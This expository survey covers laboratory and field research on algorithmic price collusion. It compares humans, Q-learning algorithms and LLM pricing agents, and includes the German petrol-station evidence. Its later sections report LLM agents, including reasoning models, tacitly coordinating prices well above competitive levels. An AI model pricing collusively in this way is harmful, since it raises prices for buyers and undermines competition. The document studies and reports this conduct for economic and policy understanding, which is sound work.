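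Against a single algorithm the cycle doesn't pay, as in the two-seller example. Undercutting earns 180 in both markets, but a cooperating seller gets half the buyers with one rival and only a third with two. These are the average profits for the four strategies that Werner considered, with the market price each produces:

| Person's strategy | Profit a round against one algorithm | Profit a round against two algorithms | Average market price |
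|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 120 | 80 | 4 |
| Alternate between 3 and 1 | 105 | 100 | 2 |
| Alternate between 2 and 1 | 75 | 70 | 1.5 |
| Always charge 1 | 45 | 40 | 1 |

Werner estimated the share of people who used each strategy in the last supergame. Against one algorithm, 61% always cooperated, 29% alternated between charging 3 and 1, and 10% always charged 1. Against two algorithms, the estimates were 48%, 29% and 22%, with another 2% alternating between 2 and 1. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors mostly around 10 percentage points.

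The same share of people alternated between 3 and 1 in both markets, even though doing so lost money in one and made money in the other. Almost half the people facing two algorithms earned 80 a round when they could have earned 100. If they had all found the most profitable strategy, the market price would have averaged about 2 instead of 2.48. The price stayed high partly because people failed to exploit it, and a more sophisticated seller would have been more disruptive.

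Werner ran extra sessions in which one person played against two algorithms that can't be exploited, since a person's best response to them is to cooperate. Like win-stay lose-shift, these algorithms had scored well in training, but they punished undercutting for longer and in more complicated ways. Prices were lower than with win-stay lose-shift in all three supergames, apparently because people couldn't work out what the algorithms were doing and so weren't deterred from undercutting.

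### What would the machines have charged without the person?

The finding that one person did not lower prices in three-seller markets depends on the baseline. The three-algorithm figure of 2.26 is an average over 1,000 separately trained markets. Algorithms in only about 1% of those markets learned the rule that people faced in the experiment. Algorithms in many of the others learned less effective rules, including 38% where they did not punish undercutting at all.

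Three copies of the rule that people faced would do much better. From almost any starting prices, they would all charge 4 within two rounds and stay there. Compared with that market, one person lowered the price from 4 to 2.48, and two people lowered it to 1.32.

The right comparison depends on how firms get their algorithms. If each firm uses whatever its own training produces, three algorithms will often fail to collude, leaving little for a person to disrupt. If all three firms buy the same carefully tested product, replacing one algorithm with a person disrupts collusion considerably. Even then, the effect varies between markets, because a person who always cooperates leaves the price at 4. Only 21 people played against two algorithms, so the average of 2.48 could easily have been somewhat different with another group.

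The two-seller markets don't have this problem, because nearly all pairs of algorithms ended up charging close to 4. The price of 2.61 was well below Collina and colleagues' two-seller ceiling, but only random punishment reaches that ceiling, and Werner's algorithm just charged 1.

### Two people and one algorithm

Prices in the experiment were lowest when two people faced one algorithm. With two people, both cooperation and exploitation required them to act together, but they couldn't talk to each other.

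Suppose all three sellers have charged 1. In the next round the algorithm charges 4, and if both people do the same, all three are back at the high price. If only one person charges 4, that person sells nothing, the other serves all 60 buyers at a price of 1, and the algorithm goes back to 1. Raising prices in small steps doesn't work either. If both people try a price of 2, the algorithm stays at 1 and sells to every buyer. Three people could in principle climb from 1 to 2 to 3 by following one another, but this algorithm does not follow others to prices between 1 and 4.

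Some markets held a price of 4, but in most of them people ended up always charging 1. Markets with three people and no algorithm kept prices higher, so people's competitiveness alone does not explain the low prices. The people kept the algorithm from sustaining its high price, but its rigid rule also disrupted any arrangement they might have reached between themselves.

*Competition Between Human and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Markets* (Schauer and Schnurr, 2022) reports a similar dip. Schauer and Schnurr let people and learning algorithms compete in near real time, and compared these markets with all-human and all-algorithm ones. People and algorithms colluded tacitly, but less than in either of the unmixed markets. Schauer and Schnurr describe the findings as preliminary. If they hold up, buyers are best off with a mix of people and algorithms, and removing either the last algorithm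 or the last person could raise prices.

### A more accommodating algorithm

Another experiment with two people and one algorithm gave the opposite result. *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) found that replacing one of three people with an algorithm made high prices more common.

Sellers in the experiment could charge only 100 or 60. If all three charged the high price, each earned 800. If one charged the low price, it earned 1,440 and the other two earned nothing. If two charged the low price, they earned 720 each, and if all three did, each earned 480. The 309 participants played three supergames of 20 to 24 rounds.

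The algorithm followed a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of starting with cooperation and then copying the other player's last move. With two rivals to copy, it always charged the high price if both had just done so, charged it with 50% probability if only one had, and never charged it if neither had. Normann and Sternberg wrote this rule themselves, so the experiment tests how people respond to a cooperative algorithm, not what algorithms learn.

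In the third supergame, when participants knew only that there was a 50% chance of an algorithm being present, sellers chose the high price 51% of the time in markets with an algorithm and 22% of the time in all-human markets. When participants knew whether one was present, the figures were 38% and 28%. All these figures exclude the opening and closing rounds. The effect is statistically significant in the uncertain sessions, and in the later supergames when both kinds of session are combined, but not in the full-information sessions alone. In the first supergame, the algorithm made no clear difference.

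Whether people knew about the algorithm had no significant effect on prices, which suggests that they weren't set on exploiting a machine. But they had a low opinion of algorithms. At the end, people who had faced an algorithm put the probability that one had been in their market at 46% on average, while those who had not put it at 58%. People who had seen more failed attempts at cooperation were more inclined to suspect an algorithm, although the algorithm had made cooperation more likely.

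Normann and Sternberg explain the higher prices by the doubts that sellers have about one another. Suppose a seller thinks that each human rival is equally likely to cooperate until somebody undercuts or to undercut from the start. With two human rivals, there is a 1 in 4 chance that both cooperate. Charging the high price then earns 800 in every round. Otherwise it earns nothing in the first round and 480 in every later one. Undercutting earns 840 on average in the first round and 480 afterwards. With a discount factor of $\delta$, starting with the high price is worth it if

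$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{800}{1-\delta} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{480\,\delta}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 840 + \frac{480\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

that is, if $\delta \ge 8/9$, or about 0.89. If one of the two rivals is the algorithm, and the seller knows that it begins by cooperating, only one rival remains in doubt. The threshold falls to 17/21, or about 0.81.

The algorithm would give a seller who had no doubts about the others slightly more reason to undercut, because it charges the low price only half the time after a lone seller undercuts. The threshold for such a seller rises from 0.67 to 0.69. But in earlier experiments on cooperation, which Normann and Sternberg cite, the threshold that allows for doubt predicted people's behaviour better.

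This also helps explain why the result differs from Werner's. If one person charges the high price and the other undercuts, the tit-for-tat algorithm has a 50% chance of charging the high price in the next round. Under Werner's rule, the algorithm would charge 1. Having only two prices also helped, because the two people did not have to agree on how high to go.

But leniency doesn't always raise prices. In the laboratory markets of *Algorithmic Price Recommendations and Collusion* (2025), sellers set their own prices but saw an algorithm's suggestions. An algorithm that recommended a collusive strategy with soft punishments lowered prices. Another recommended a strategy that no seller could gain by abandoning, even after someone had undercut the others. It led to a wider range of outcomes, some more collusive.

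The benefit of tit-for-tat disappeared in larger markets. An earlier version of the paper, *Hybrid Collusion* (2021), also reports markets with four sellers, who chose the high price 19.1% of the time with an algorithm and 16.5% without. The difference was not significant. The calculation about doubt may explain this result. With four sellers and that experiment's profits, the threshold is about 0.95 for four people and 0.92 for three people and an algorithm. Even with the algorithm's help, cooperation is riskier than it is for three people on their own.

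In every supergame, participants whose decisions were made by the tit-for-tat algorithm earned less than their human rivals, because it kept charging the high price in rounds when others undercut. A firm would therefore prefer a competitor to adopt such an algorithm first. Participants in these experiments could not choose whether to use the algorithm, whereas in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) people decide whether to hand over their pricing.

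### Given time, people may join in

When people play for hundreds of rounds, early disruption can give way to almost complete collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 40 students each played 600 rounds against one algorithm. Both sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and the market price was 120 divided by the total quantity. If each produced 3 units, the outcome when both consider only the current round, the price was 20 and each earned 40. If each produced the minimum of 0.1 units, the price was 600 and each earned 69.

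Zhou and colleagues designed the algorithm to pull people towards the minimum while taking more than half of the gains. It looked at the person's last quantity and set its own so that

$$\pi_A - 40 = 1.296\,(\pi_H - 40),$$

where $\pi_A$ is the algorithm's profit and $\pi_H$ is what the person would earn by repeating that quantity. The person's gain over the competitive profit of 40 was always smaller than the algorithm's, but the two grew together. Among steady quantities, the best a person could do was to produce 0.1, which would earn the person about 65 a round and the algorithm about 73.

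People took a while to discover this. Their median quantity fell from 2.01 in the first 50 rounds to 0.12 in rounds 201 to 400 and 0.10 in the last 200, and the median price rose from 29 to 558. Some people kept producing much more, which raised the mean over the last 300 rounds to 0.92 units, compared with 0.27 for the median person.

Zhou and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which people played each other under the same profit formula. The median quantity in that experiment was 3.17 in the first 400 rounds and fell to 0.57 in the next 400. By this comparison, people reached collusion with the algorithm after about 400 rounds and with each other after about 800. The two experiments were separate and differed in some procedures, so the comparison is only rough.

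As in Werner's three-seller markets, a more cunning person could have done better. If the algorithm claims too large a share of the gains, alternating between small and large quantities earns a person more than steady cooperation. For example, with a factor of 3 instead of 1.296, switching between 0.1 and 0.9 earns about 60 a round, while staying at 0.1 earns 54. Zhou and colleagues chose 1.296 because it is the largest factor at which no two-round cycle of this kind beats steady cooperation. They found that three-round cycles still could, but most students settled at or near the minimum anyway.

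This market had only one algorithm, so it could not test whether the students would disrupt coordination among machines. The experiment is better evidence of how long people take to start colluding with an algorithm. After 50 rounds in Zhou's market, the price was still much closer to the competitive 20 than to 600, so an experiment that stopped there would have found that people mostly resist collusion with algorithms. Werner's participants played 53 rounds in total, and Normann and Sternberg's played 65.

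In an actual market, four hundred rounds would take more than a year with one price change a day, but less than three weeks with one an hour. More time may not be enough where several people have to act together. In Werner's markets with two people and one algorithm, prices were still close to the competitive level in the later supergames, although each person was also paired with a new human partner in every supergame.

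### People and LLM sellers

The algorithms in these experiments either followed simple rules or were trained with Q-learning. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put people and LLM sellers in the same market. The markets in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) contain only LLM firms. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), a study of markets in which both buyers and sellers make offers, lists the absence of people among its limitations.

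*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. Participants used a dashboard like those that online sellers use to automate their prices. Each chose a starting price and a rule for what to do after winning or losing the sale, and the rule then competed with another participant's rule for 50 periods. LLMs also filled in the dashboard, but they competed only against other LLMs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced substantially higher prices than people did, while other models produced low prices.

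The difference came from the rules the models chose. Reasoning models often picked tit-for-tat, while the others more often picked rules that undercut the rival. Because every seller's rule is written down in full, researchers could easily run people's rules against the LLMs' rules. That would show how the rules fare against each other, but not how people and LLMs adapt to each other during play.

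The older experiments suggest that if reasoning models also play something like tit-for-tat when they set prices round by round, people in small markets may find it easier to collude with them than with other people. Exploiting them would probably be harder than exploiting Werner's algorithm, which went back to a price of 4 after every reset, however often the same person had undercut it. An LLM agent with a record of past prices could recognise a rival that keeps alternating between 3 and 1, and stop going back to 4.

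## When people choose whether to delegate and can override

In the laboratory markets described so far, economists decided which sellers would be algorithms. Real firms decide this themselves, and many can still change the algorithm's price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), by Normann, Rulié, Stypa and Werner, gave laboratory sellers the same options. Access to a highly collusive algorithm lowered prices, because many people refused to use it and many who received its advice repeatedly overrode it.

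### An algorithm that sellers may refuse

The experiment used Werner's two-seller market and the same win-stay lose-shift algorithm. The algorithm charges the monopoly price of 4, drops to 1 after an undercut, and returns to 4 once both sellers have charged 1. Normann and colleagues recruited 300 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam and assigned 100 to each of three versions. In the first, people set every price themselves. In the second, sellers could delegate to the algorithm at the start of each supergame but couldn't override its prices until the supergame ended. In the third, sellers could choose to receive the algorithm's recommendations and still enter a different price in any round. Everyone played five supergames, with a new random pairing for each.

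Participants had good reason to use the algorithm. They had practised against it for 15 rounds, and before each choice they saw average profits from Werner's experiment. Sellers there had made 2,120 each when both used the algorithm and 1,313 each when both priced by hand. When only one used it, that seller had made 1,190 and the other 1,577. So delegating gained a seller 543 if the rival also delegated and lost 123 if the rival didn't. On those figures, delegating was the better choice for anyone who thought the rival was at least 19% likely to delegate.

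| | No algorithm | Full delegation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers using the algorithm, first supergame | – | 70% | 86% |
| Sellers using the algorithm, final supergame | – | 47% | 77% |
| Average market price, first supergame | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, final supergame | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Across all supergames, between 45% and 86% of sellers used the algorithm. More sellers used it when they could override it. This fits earlier research by Dietvorst and others on "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than a person. In both versions, fewer sellers used it over time.

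Full delegation raised prices at first. By the final supergame, people with no algorithm were charging the most, because they had gradually learned to keep prices up. The difference is clear when they are compared with sellers who had recommendations (p < 0.01), but less certain when they are compared with sellers who could fully delegate. The second difference is significant at the 5% level in a regression, but a simpler test that compares whole groups of participants gives p = 0.11.

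### Undercutting a rival who has delegated

When both sellers fully delegated, they charged 4 in every round. But after the first supergame, both sellers fully delegated in only about a quarter of pairs. In about half of pairs, one seller delegated and the other set prices manually.

The manual seller in a mixed pair could have charged 4 every time and shared the monopoly profit. Only 26.6% of manual sellers did so consistently. In 44 of the 127 mixed markets, or 34.6%, the manual seller undercut the algorithm, charged 1 to reset it, and then undercut it again. Sellers who had delegated earned 21.1 a round in those markets and 90.4 in the other mixed markets.

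As in Werner's two-seller markets, this cycle didn't pay. The manual seller earns 15 less per round than they would by charging 4, while the seller who delegated earns an average of 15 instead of 120. Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants cared more about beating their rival than about their own earnings. Given the practice rounds and the profit figures, the researchers doubt that participants misunderstood the algorithm.

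Spite may not be the whole explanation. Normann and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko in which people played against a robot that punished a single defection forever. They knew its strategy, and no other person's earnings were at stake, but most still defected too often. So some people will undercut a predictable partner even when they can't hurt anybody, perhaps out of curiosity or impatience. Undercutting was also cheap, since following the cycle through the final supergame would have cost a participant around €2, and that supergame had only a one in five chance of counting for payment.

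The cycle helps to explain why people stopped delegating. In the first supergame, 59% of those who delegated and met a manual seller earned less than the average for two manual sellers. They could also see the other person's earnings, which in mixed markets were about two thirds higher than their own. In the final supergame, more than half of the participants priced by hand, even though delegating was still the better choice on average. Sellers facing a rival who had delegated earned 120 if they delegated too and 101 if they didn't. Against a manual rival, the figures were 72 and 43.

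### Who goes on pricing by hand

Mixed markets account for only part of the low final price. All 60 buyers normally buy, so the average price in each kind of market is the two sellers' joint profit divided by 60. In the final supergame, this price was 4 where both sellers delegated, about 2.9 where one did, and about 1.4 where neither did. Sellers in the version without an algorithm averaged 3.12. Most of the shortfall therefore came from pairs in which both sellers had declined the algorithm, even though their market was then identical to the one without an algorithm.

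Part of the reason is that sellers who wanted to undercut had to do it by hand, while those who meant to keep the price at 4 could leave that to the algorithm. The gap already existed in the first supergame, when pairs who had both refused the algorithm averaged 1.64 and pairs who had never been offered it averaged 2.52 (p < 0.05). Normann and colleagues suggest two further reasons. Manual sellers often began by testing whether the rival had delegated, which could spoil later cooperation between two people. Sellers who had been through the undercutting cycle, on either side, may also have become less willing to cooperate.

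This selection makes the share of AI sellers in a market harder to interpret. In Werner's experiment, where people had no choice about their role, an estimated 61% of those facing one algorithm always cooperated in the last supergame. Among people who had chosen to price by hand, the figure was 26.6%. The numbers come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a market where half the sellers chose an algorithm contains more disruptive people than one where an experimenter replaced half at random.

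### Overruling the algorithm's advice

Prices were lowest in the version where the most people signed up for the algorithm. The sign-up rate there, 77% to 86%, overstates the AI share because many people changed the prices the algorithm proposed. They followed its recommendation to charge 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the supergame. When it recommended 1, between 32% and 43% charged more.

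Both kinds of override kept prices down. Charging less than 4 set off a punishment, and charging more than 1 during the punishment prolonged it. The advice to charge 1 lasted an average of 1.68 rounds where both sellers had signed up and 3.06 where only one had, compared with 1.25 in mixed markets with full delegation. One pair received this advice for 39 rounds. After a market's first punishment ended and the algorithm recommended 4 again, participants departed from that recommendation 63% of the time.

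As a result, two sellers who both received the algorithm's advice earned 69 each per round, but would have earned 120 each if they had not overridden it. They also did worse than people who received no advice. In the final supergame, sellers in all three versions opened with similar prices. People without an algorithm then stayed near their opening price, while in the other two versions the price usually dropped in the second round.

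Normann and colleagues think people stopped trusting particular recommendations without rejecting the algorithm as a whole. Someone who charges 4 on its advice and loses every buyer to the rival has reason to ignore the next suggestion. Normann and colleagues cite a forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, in which people relied much less on an algorithm after seeing it make one mistake, while a similar mistake by a human adviser had little effect.

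Overriding also makes it harder for participants to tell whether a rival is using the algorithm. After each supergame, participants estimated the probability that their rival had used it. With full delegation, the average estimate was 81% when the rival had used the algorithm and 38% when the rival had not. With recommendations, the averages were 59% and 46%. Sellers who can't tell whether a rival is following the algorithm have less reason to expect the rival to punish an undercut and then forgive it.

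### Advice that everyone receives

Hunold and Werner's *Algorithmic Price Recommendations and Collusion* helps separate overriding from selection, because participants did not choose whether to receive advice. The experiment put 162 people into three-seller markets with 30 buyers and prices from 1 to 10. In two of the three versions, an algorithm recommended a price each round, the same one for all three sellers. Participants again departed from the advice in both directions. On average, they charged 3.55 less than recommended when the algorithm proposed the monopoly price of 10, and 1.77 more than recommended during punishments.

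How much this mattered depended on the punishment. One algorithm recommended a price of 1 for three rounds after any departure from 10. The other, more lenient algorithm recommended the lowest price from the previous round and returned to 10 once all three sellers had charged the same price. The lenient algorithm led to more undercutting. Sellers cannot gain by undercutting a recommended price of 1, but they can gain by undercutting the lenient algorithm's higher recommendations. Three sellers who all charge 10 earn 100 each, while one who drops to 9 earns 270. The lenient algorithm then recommends 9, so a seller who charges 8 while the others comply earns 240 instead of 90, and the next recommendation is 8.

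In 86% of markets with advice, someone departed from it in the first round. With the lenient algorithm, the first punishment lasted 5.4 rounds on average. In many groups, everyone ended up charging 1 and ignoring the algorithm, which kept recommending 10 because all their prices were equal.

The harsher algorithm left the average price about the same as without advice, but it made prices vary more between groups. Group averages ranged from 1.45 to 7.96 with this algorithm and from 2.62 to 4.94 without one. In the groups with higher prices, prices settled near the monopoly level after the first punishment. In the groups with lower prices, someone undercut the recommended price almost every time it returned to 10.

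Hunold and Werner traced some of the difference to how willing people were to punish unfair treatment, which they measured with a questionnaire. Recommendations lowered prices among sellers who were unwilling to punish, but that effect weakened or reversed as willingness rose. Each version had only six independent groups across all three supergames, so this result is tentative. If it holds, the power to override protects buyers only from some sellers. Hunold and Werner warn that a supplier who understood its customers could target its advice at those most likely to collude.

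### Writing the rule in advance

A person can also keep control by writing the pricing rule and then letting it run. In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, 966 people used a dashboard to write rules that set prices from 2 to 10. They could revise their rules between supergames but not during the 50 periods of each one, so nobody could override a price on impulse.

The design of the dashboard strongly affected the rules people wrote. With no guidance, the market price averaged 3.43. A short warning about price wars raised it by 0.70. Another version explained that both sellers would profit from a tit-for-tat rule with a starting price of 10, and included a button that filled in the rule. This raised the price the most, by 1.85, but still only 40% of the rules people submitted were of the tit-for-tat type. A chatbot that gave neutral advice made no clear difference.

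Because each rule was complete, Hillenbrand and colleagues could pair rules from people who had seen the button with rules from people who had received no guidance. In these mixed pairs, the price was 0.63 higher than when neither person had received guidance. One seller who had seen the dashboard's suggestion could therefore raise the price a little against an independent rival, but by much less than when both had seen it.

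Among the language models that filled in the dashboard, GLM-5 with reasoning mode on produced the highest prices, above those of any group of people, including the group with the button. When Hillenbrand and colleagues ran every pairing of their five model set-ups, the average price was 3.55, not clearly different from the average for people without guidance. The average was 5.20 in the 15 pairs where both models were reasoning.

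Hillenbrand and colleagues note that keeping a person in charge of writing the rule doesn't block the software supplier's influence, since the supplier exerts it through that person. But they think people may still hold prices below what reasoning models would set if firms left pricing entirely to the models.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which firms use pricing algorithms. German petrol stations are the best-studied case, since their prices are public and software that learns from market data became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that adopting the software raised margins (price minus cost) only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station had adopted it.

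The software did not raise margins at stations with no local competitors. If it worked mainly by predicting demand better, it should have raised margins at those stations too. This suggests that it raised margins elsewhere by softening competition.

Accounts of the research differ on the size of the effect. An early working paper by Assad reported that margins in two-station markets rose by 28% when both stations adopted and did not change when only one did. In an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the increase at almost 40% for markets of two or three stations that all adopted. A summary of a talk by Ershov, published by the marketing research institute MSI (2024), gives 30%. In all of these accounts, the rise came with full adoption.

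For two sellers, this is close to what Werner found in the laboratory:

| Sellers using an algorithm | Laboratory price (Werner) | Margins at German stations (early estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.48 | Baseline |
| One | 2.61 | No change |
| Both | 3.97 | Up 28% |

With three sellers, the field results are stronger evidence than the laboratory results that one non-adopter is enough to disrupt coordination. In the laboratory, replacing one of Werner's three algorithms with a person did not significantly lower the price. In Germany, margins in three-station markets did not rise while any station had yet to adopt algorithmic pricing.

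### How sure is the German result?

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov describe four signs: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, soon after the software became widely available.

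Some of these classifications must be wrong, and the errors matter most in markets that appear to have one adopter. If that station had changed its habits without adopting, the market had no adopters, and one would expect no rise in margins even if a lone algorithm would raise them. If the other station had also adopted but didn't trigger the test, the market had two adopters, and its margins would make partial adoption look more harmful than it is.

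Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins. For example, a station might buy the software because a price war has started nearby. To address this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for support from the brand's headquarters. Such support makes a station more likely to adopt and presumably has little to do with local conditions. The method would mislead if headquarters also made another change that raised margins at the same time.

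Even a station correctly identified as a non-adopter may not have a person setting prices by hand. It could be using an older program with fixed rules or taking its prices from headquarters. The data also do not show whether two adopters bought the same program, which matters in competition law too. The German evidence is therefore about stations that had not adopted this kind of software, some of which probably had people setting prices by hand.

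It is also unclear how the non-adopter keeps margins down. Clark and Ershov report that once all stations in a market had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. Its response to price increases did not change. When only one station has adopted, only that station can respond that fast. If the other station's manager notices price cuts a day late, the station using the algorithm gains a day of extra sales whenever it undercuts, so the algorithm may be what first cuts the high price. The manager would then disrupt coordination by reacting slowly, without undercutting anyone.

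On average, the German two-station markets show no sign of the effect Brown and MacKay predict, in which one faster seller raises prices for everybody. The speed difference between adopters and others may have been too small, or the algorithms may not have committed to the kind of rule the theory requires.

Evidence from online retail is harder to interpret. Wieting and Sapi's *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, later published with Hanspach as a co-author, analysed more than two months of prices for about 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. It looked at the Buy Box, the offer the site displays most prominently. Algorithmic sellers sometimes raised the Buy Box price and sometimes lowered it, and they benefited from one another's presence, which Wieting and Sapi consider consistent with collusion. This agrees with the German finding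 that algorithms do better alongside other algorithms, but it doesn't show that one manual seller is enough to bring the price back down.

### Would managers do the same?

The delegation experiment's participants were about 24 years old on average and earned €18.61 each. A firm would probably question a manager who gave up an eighth of its profit to hurt a competitor, as the undercutting cycle requires. Managers can also usually see only a competitor's prices, not its profits, so they have less opportunity to enjoy beating it or to resent being beaten.

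But managers may undercut for other reasons. They may overestimate what it will earn them, as some did in the research by Han, Huffman and Liu. Some firms also reward managers for market share, so a manager can benefit from taking a competitor's customers even when it lowers the firm's profit. Undercutting could therefore persist among professionals even without spite.

The German margins are a rough check on how managers at non-adopting stations responded to neighbours' software. If they had set out to punish neighbours for using it, margins in partly adopting markets should have fallen below those in markets without any software. If they had learned that cooperating with an algorithm was profitable, margins should have risen. On average, neither happened. Some managers may have punished while others cooperated, with offsetting effects, but the simplest explanation is that most kept competing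 as before.

How often people override algorithms probably varies a lot by industry. According to software developers cited by Clark and Ershov, a large majority of adopters let the algorithm run without human intervention. If that is true of petrol stations, few managers could have prolonged a punishment by accident. People are more involved in other businesses. Normann and colleagues give the examples of hotels, where algorithms recommend room prices but managers make the final decision, and a large online retailer, where the algorithm sets prices by default but staff can overwrite them. The laboratory results on advice are more relevant to these businesses, though a hotel manager with years of experience may override for better reasons than a student with 15 practice rounds.

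The fall in adoption may not carry over either. Laboratory sellers decided again at the start of every supergame whether to use the algorithm, and it could benefit them only by raising prices. Software that also tracks costs and saves staff time may be worth keeping even where a competitor who sets prices manually stops it from raising prices. Where a brand's headquarters encourages hundreds of stations to adopt the software, one manager's bad experience is less likely to end its use.

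## Whether a different AI system disrupts coordination as much as a person does

Some of the German petrol stations without the new software may have used older programs, and a neighbour's algorithm might have had trouble coordinating with any unfamiliar rival. Researchers can test whether people in particular cause the disruption by replacing one machine with a different one in a group that includes no people. In such tests, an unfamiliar machine sometimes breaks up coordination completely, but many differences between machines have little effect.

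### Strangers of the same kind

The smallest change is to replace an algorithm with another of the same type. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, did this with Q-learning algorithms in two-seller markets like those of Calvano and colleagues. They trained many pairs with identical settings except for the random seed, which determines the prices an algorithm happens to try while it learns. During training, the pairs earned 70% to 87% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, depending on the sellers' costs. Eschenbaum and colleagues then stopped the learning and matched each algorithm with one from another pair. Average profits fell to the competitive level and didn't recover with longer play.

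Each pair had developed its own routine for punishing a price cut and returning to the high price. Even pairs that settled on the same price could have very different routines, so algorithms from different pairs had no shared way to return to the high price. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this overfitting because the algorithms had learned to respond to one partner's behavior instead of learning a general way to cooperate. When the new partner's costs also differed from those in training, the profit measure fell by 72% on average.

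An unfamiliar algorithm disrupted coordination in these markets at least as much as a person did in Werner's two-seller markets.

But algorithms that were not trained together can coordinate if they have learned the same strategy. Werner's best two-seller algorithms had all learned win-stay lose-shift, so any two of them would have coordinated immediately. Eschenbaum and colleagues made collusion more robust by letting each algorithm see only its own last price, not its rival's. The algorithms then had to learn simpler patterns, which in some markets still worked with a new partner. Firms could therefore make collusion more likely by coordinating how they design their algorithms, even if each firm trains its own.

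Algorithms that kept learning after the swap eventually recovered most of their collusion, but relearning, like the original training, took too long to be practical in a real market. The original training took over two million rounds on average. Newer methods may be faster, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that neural-network learners reached collusion sooner than Q-learning in some runs.

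### Which differences matter between LLM agents

LLM agents don't usually train with one particular rival, so a new rival doesn't disrupt a routine learned with the old one. The rival's behavior matters more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan, tests several differences between sellers one at a time. The standard agent was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Each combination of sellers played ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. Prices counted as settled once they had all stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

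| Sellers | Average price | Rise above 1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| LLM agent and fixed Q-learning algorithm | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| LLM agent and Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Large model and small model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
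| Three patient LLM agents | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient LLM agents | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient LLM agents | 1.51 | 3% | Never |

(Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the final round, so it understates what the sellers charged on average.)

The short-sighted agent had instructions to give future profit no weight. In a simple model of the market, let $C$ be a seller's profit when both keep the price high, $D$ its profit when it alone undercuts, and $N$ its profit under competition. If one undercut ends cooperation for good, a seller has reason to cooperate only if its discount factor is at least

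$$\frac{D-C}{D-N}.$$

Both sellers have to meet this condition, so it fails if either one is short-sighted. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. The most profitable reply to 1.65 would have been about 1.55. The short-sighted agent charged more than that, which helps explain why the price stayed 10% above the competitive level.

Unequal data weakens the threat of punishment. If a seller's rival notices an undercut with probability $\rho$, the condition becomes

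$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-C+\rho\,(C-N)}.$$

As $\rho$ falls towards 0, the required discount factor rises towards 1. In a typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other agent tried raising its price to 1.65, got no response, and ended up at 1.55.

Both conditions apply equally to people. A shopkeeper who thinks only about this week's takings, or who rarely checks what competitors charge, would also weaken coordination.

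The Q-learning result is harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues attribute it to incompatible signals, with the LLM agent holding its price steady to invite cooperation while the Q-learning algorithm kept jumping between prices. But the Q-learning algorithm had trained with another Q-learning algorithm, and the results of Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest it might have done just as badly with an unfamiliar partner of its own type. The experiment can't separate the effect of a different method from the effect of a new partner.

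### A machine that ignores retaliation

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson tested a rival that resembles the manual seller of Collina and colleagues. Firms in this market choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. A GPT-4 agent competed against a program. Each round, the program made the most profitable choice against the output it had seen in the previous round, without accounting for how GPT-4 might react later.

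In all three runs, the average price ended within about 1% of the competitive level. In nine runs between two GPT-4 agents, average prices were between 10% and more than 80% above that level, and some prices were more than double it. GPT-4 could therefore find the competitive outcome, but it didn't stay there when its rival also held back output.

One such program could also influence several LLM agents. In a market of five unequal firms, Deshpande and Jacobson put the program in charge of the largest firm, which had a 35% share, and prices moved towards the competitive level. When the program also ran the second-largest firm, prices came very close to that level. A machine can therefore push prices in the same direction as theory predicts for a short-sighted manual seller, although the small number of runs and the age of the model make the size of the effect uncertain.

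### Why unequal size creates a leader and a follower

Replacing one of the 32-billion-parameter agents with a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family more than doubled the time prices took to settle but hardly changed the final prices. In a typical run, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds and averaged 1.82, while the smaller one changed its price 83 times and averaged 1.89. The smaller model gradually began to match the larger one, whose written reasoning had repeatedly mentioned avoiding a price war. Once the smaller model was reliably charging between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one moved to 1.75 and took slightly more of the market, but prices stayed high.

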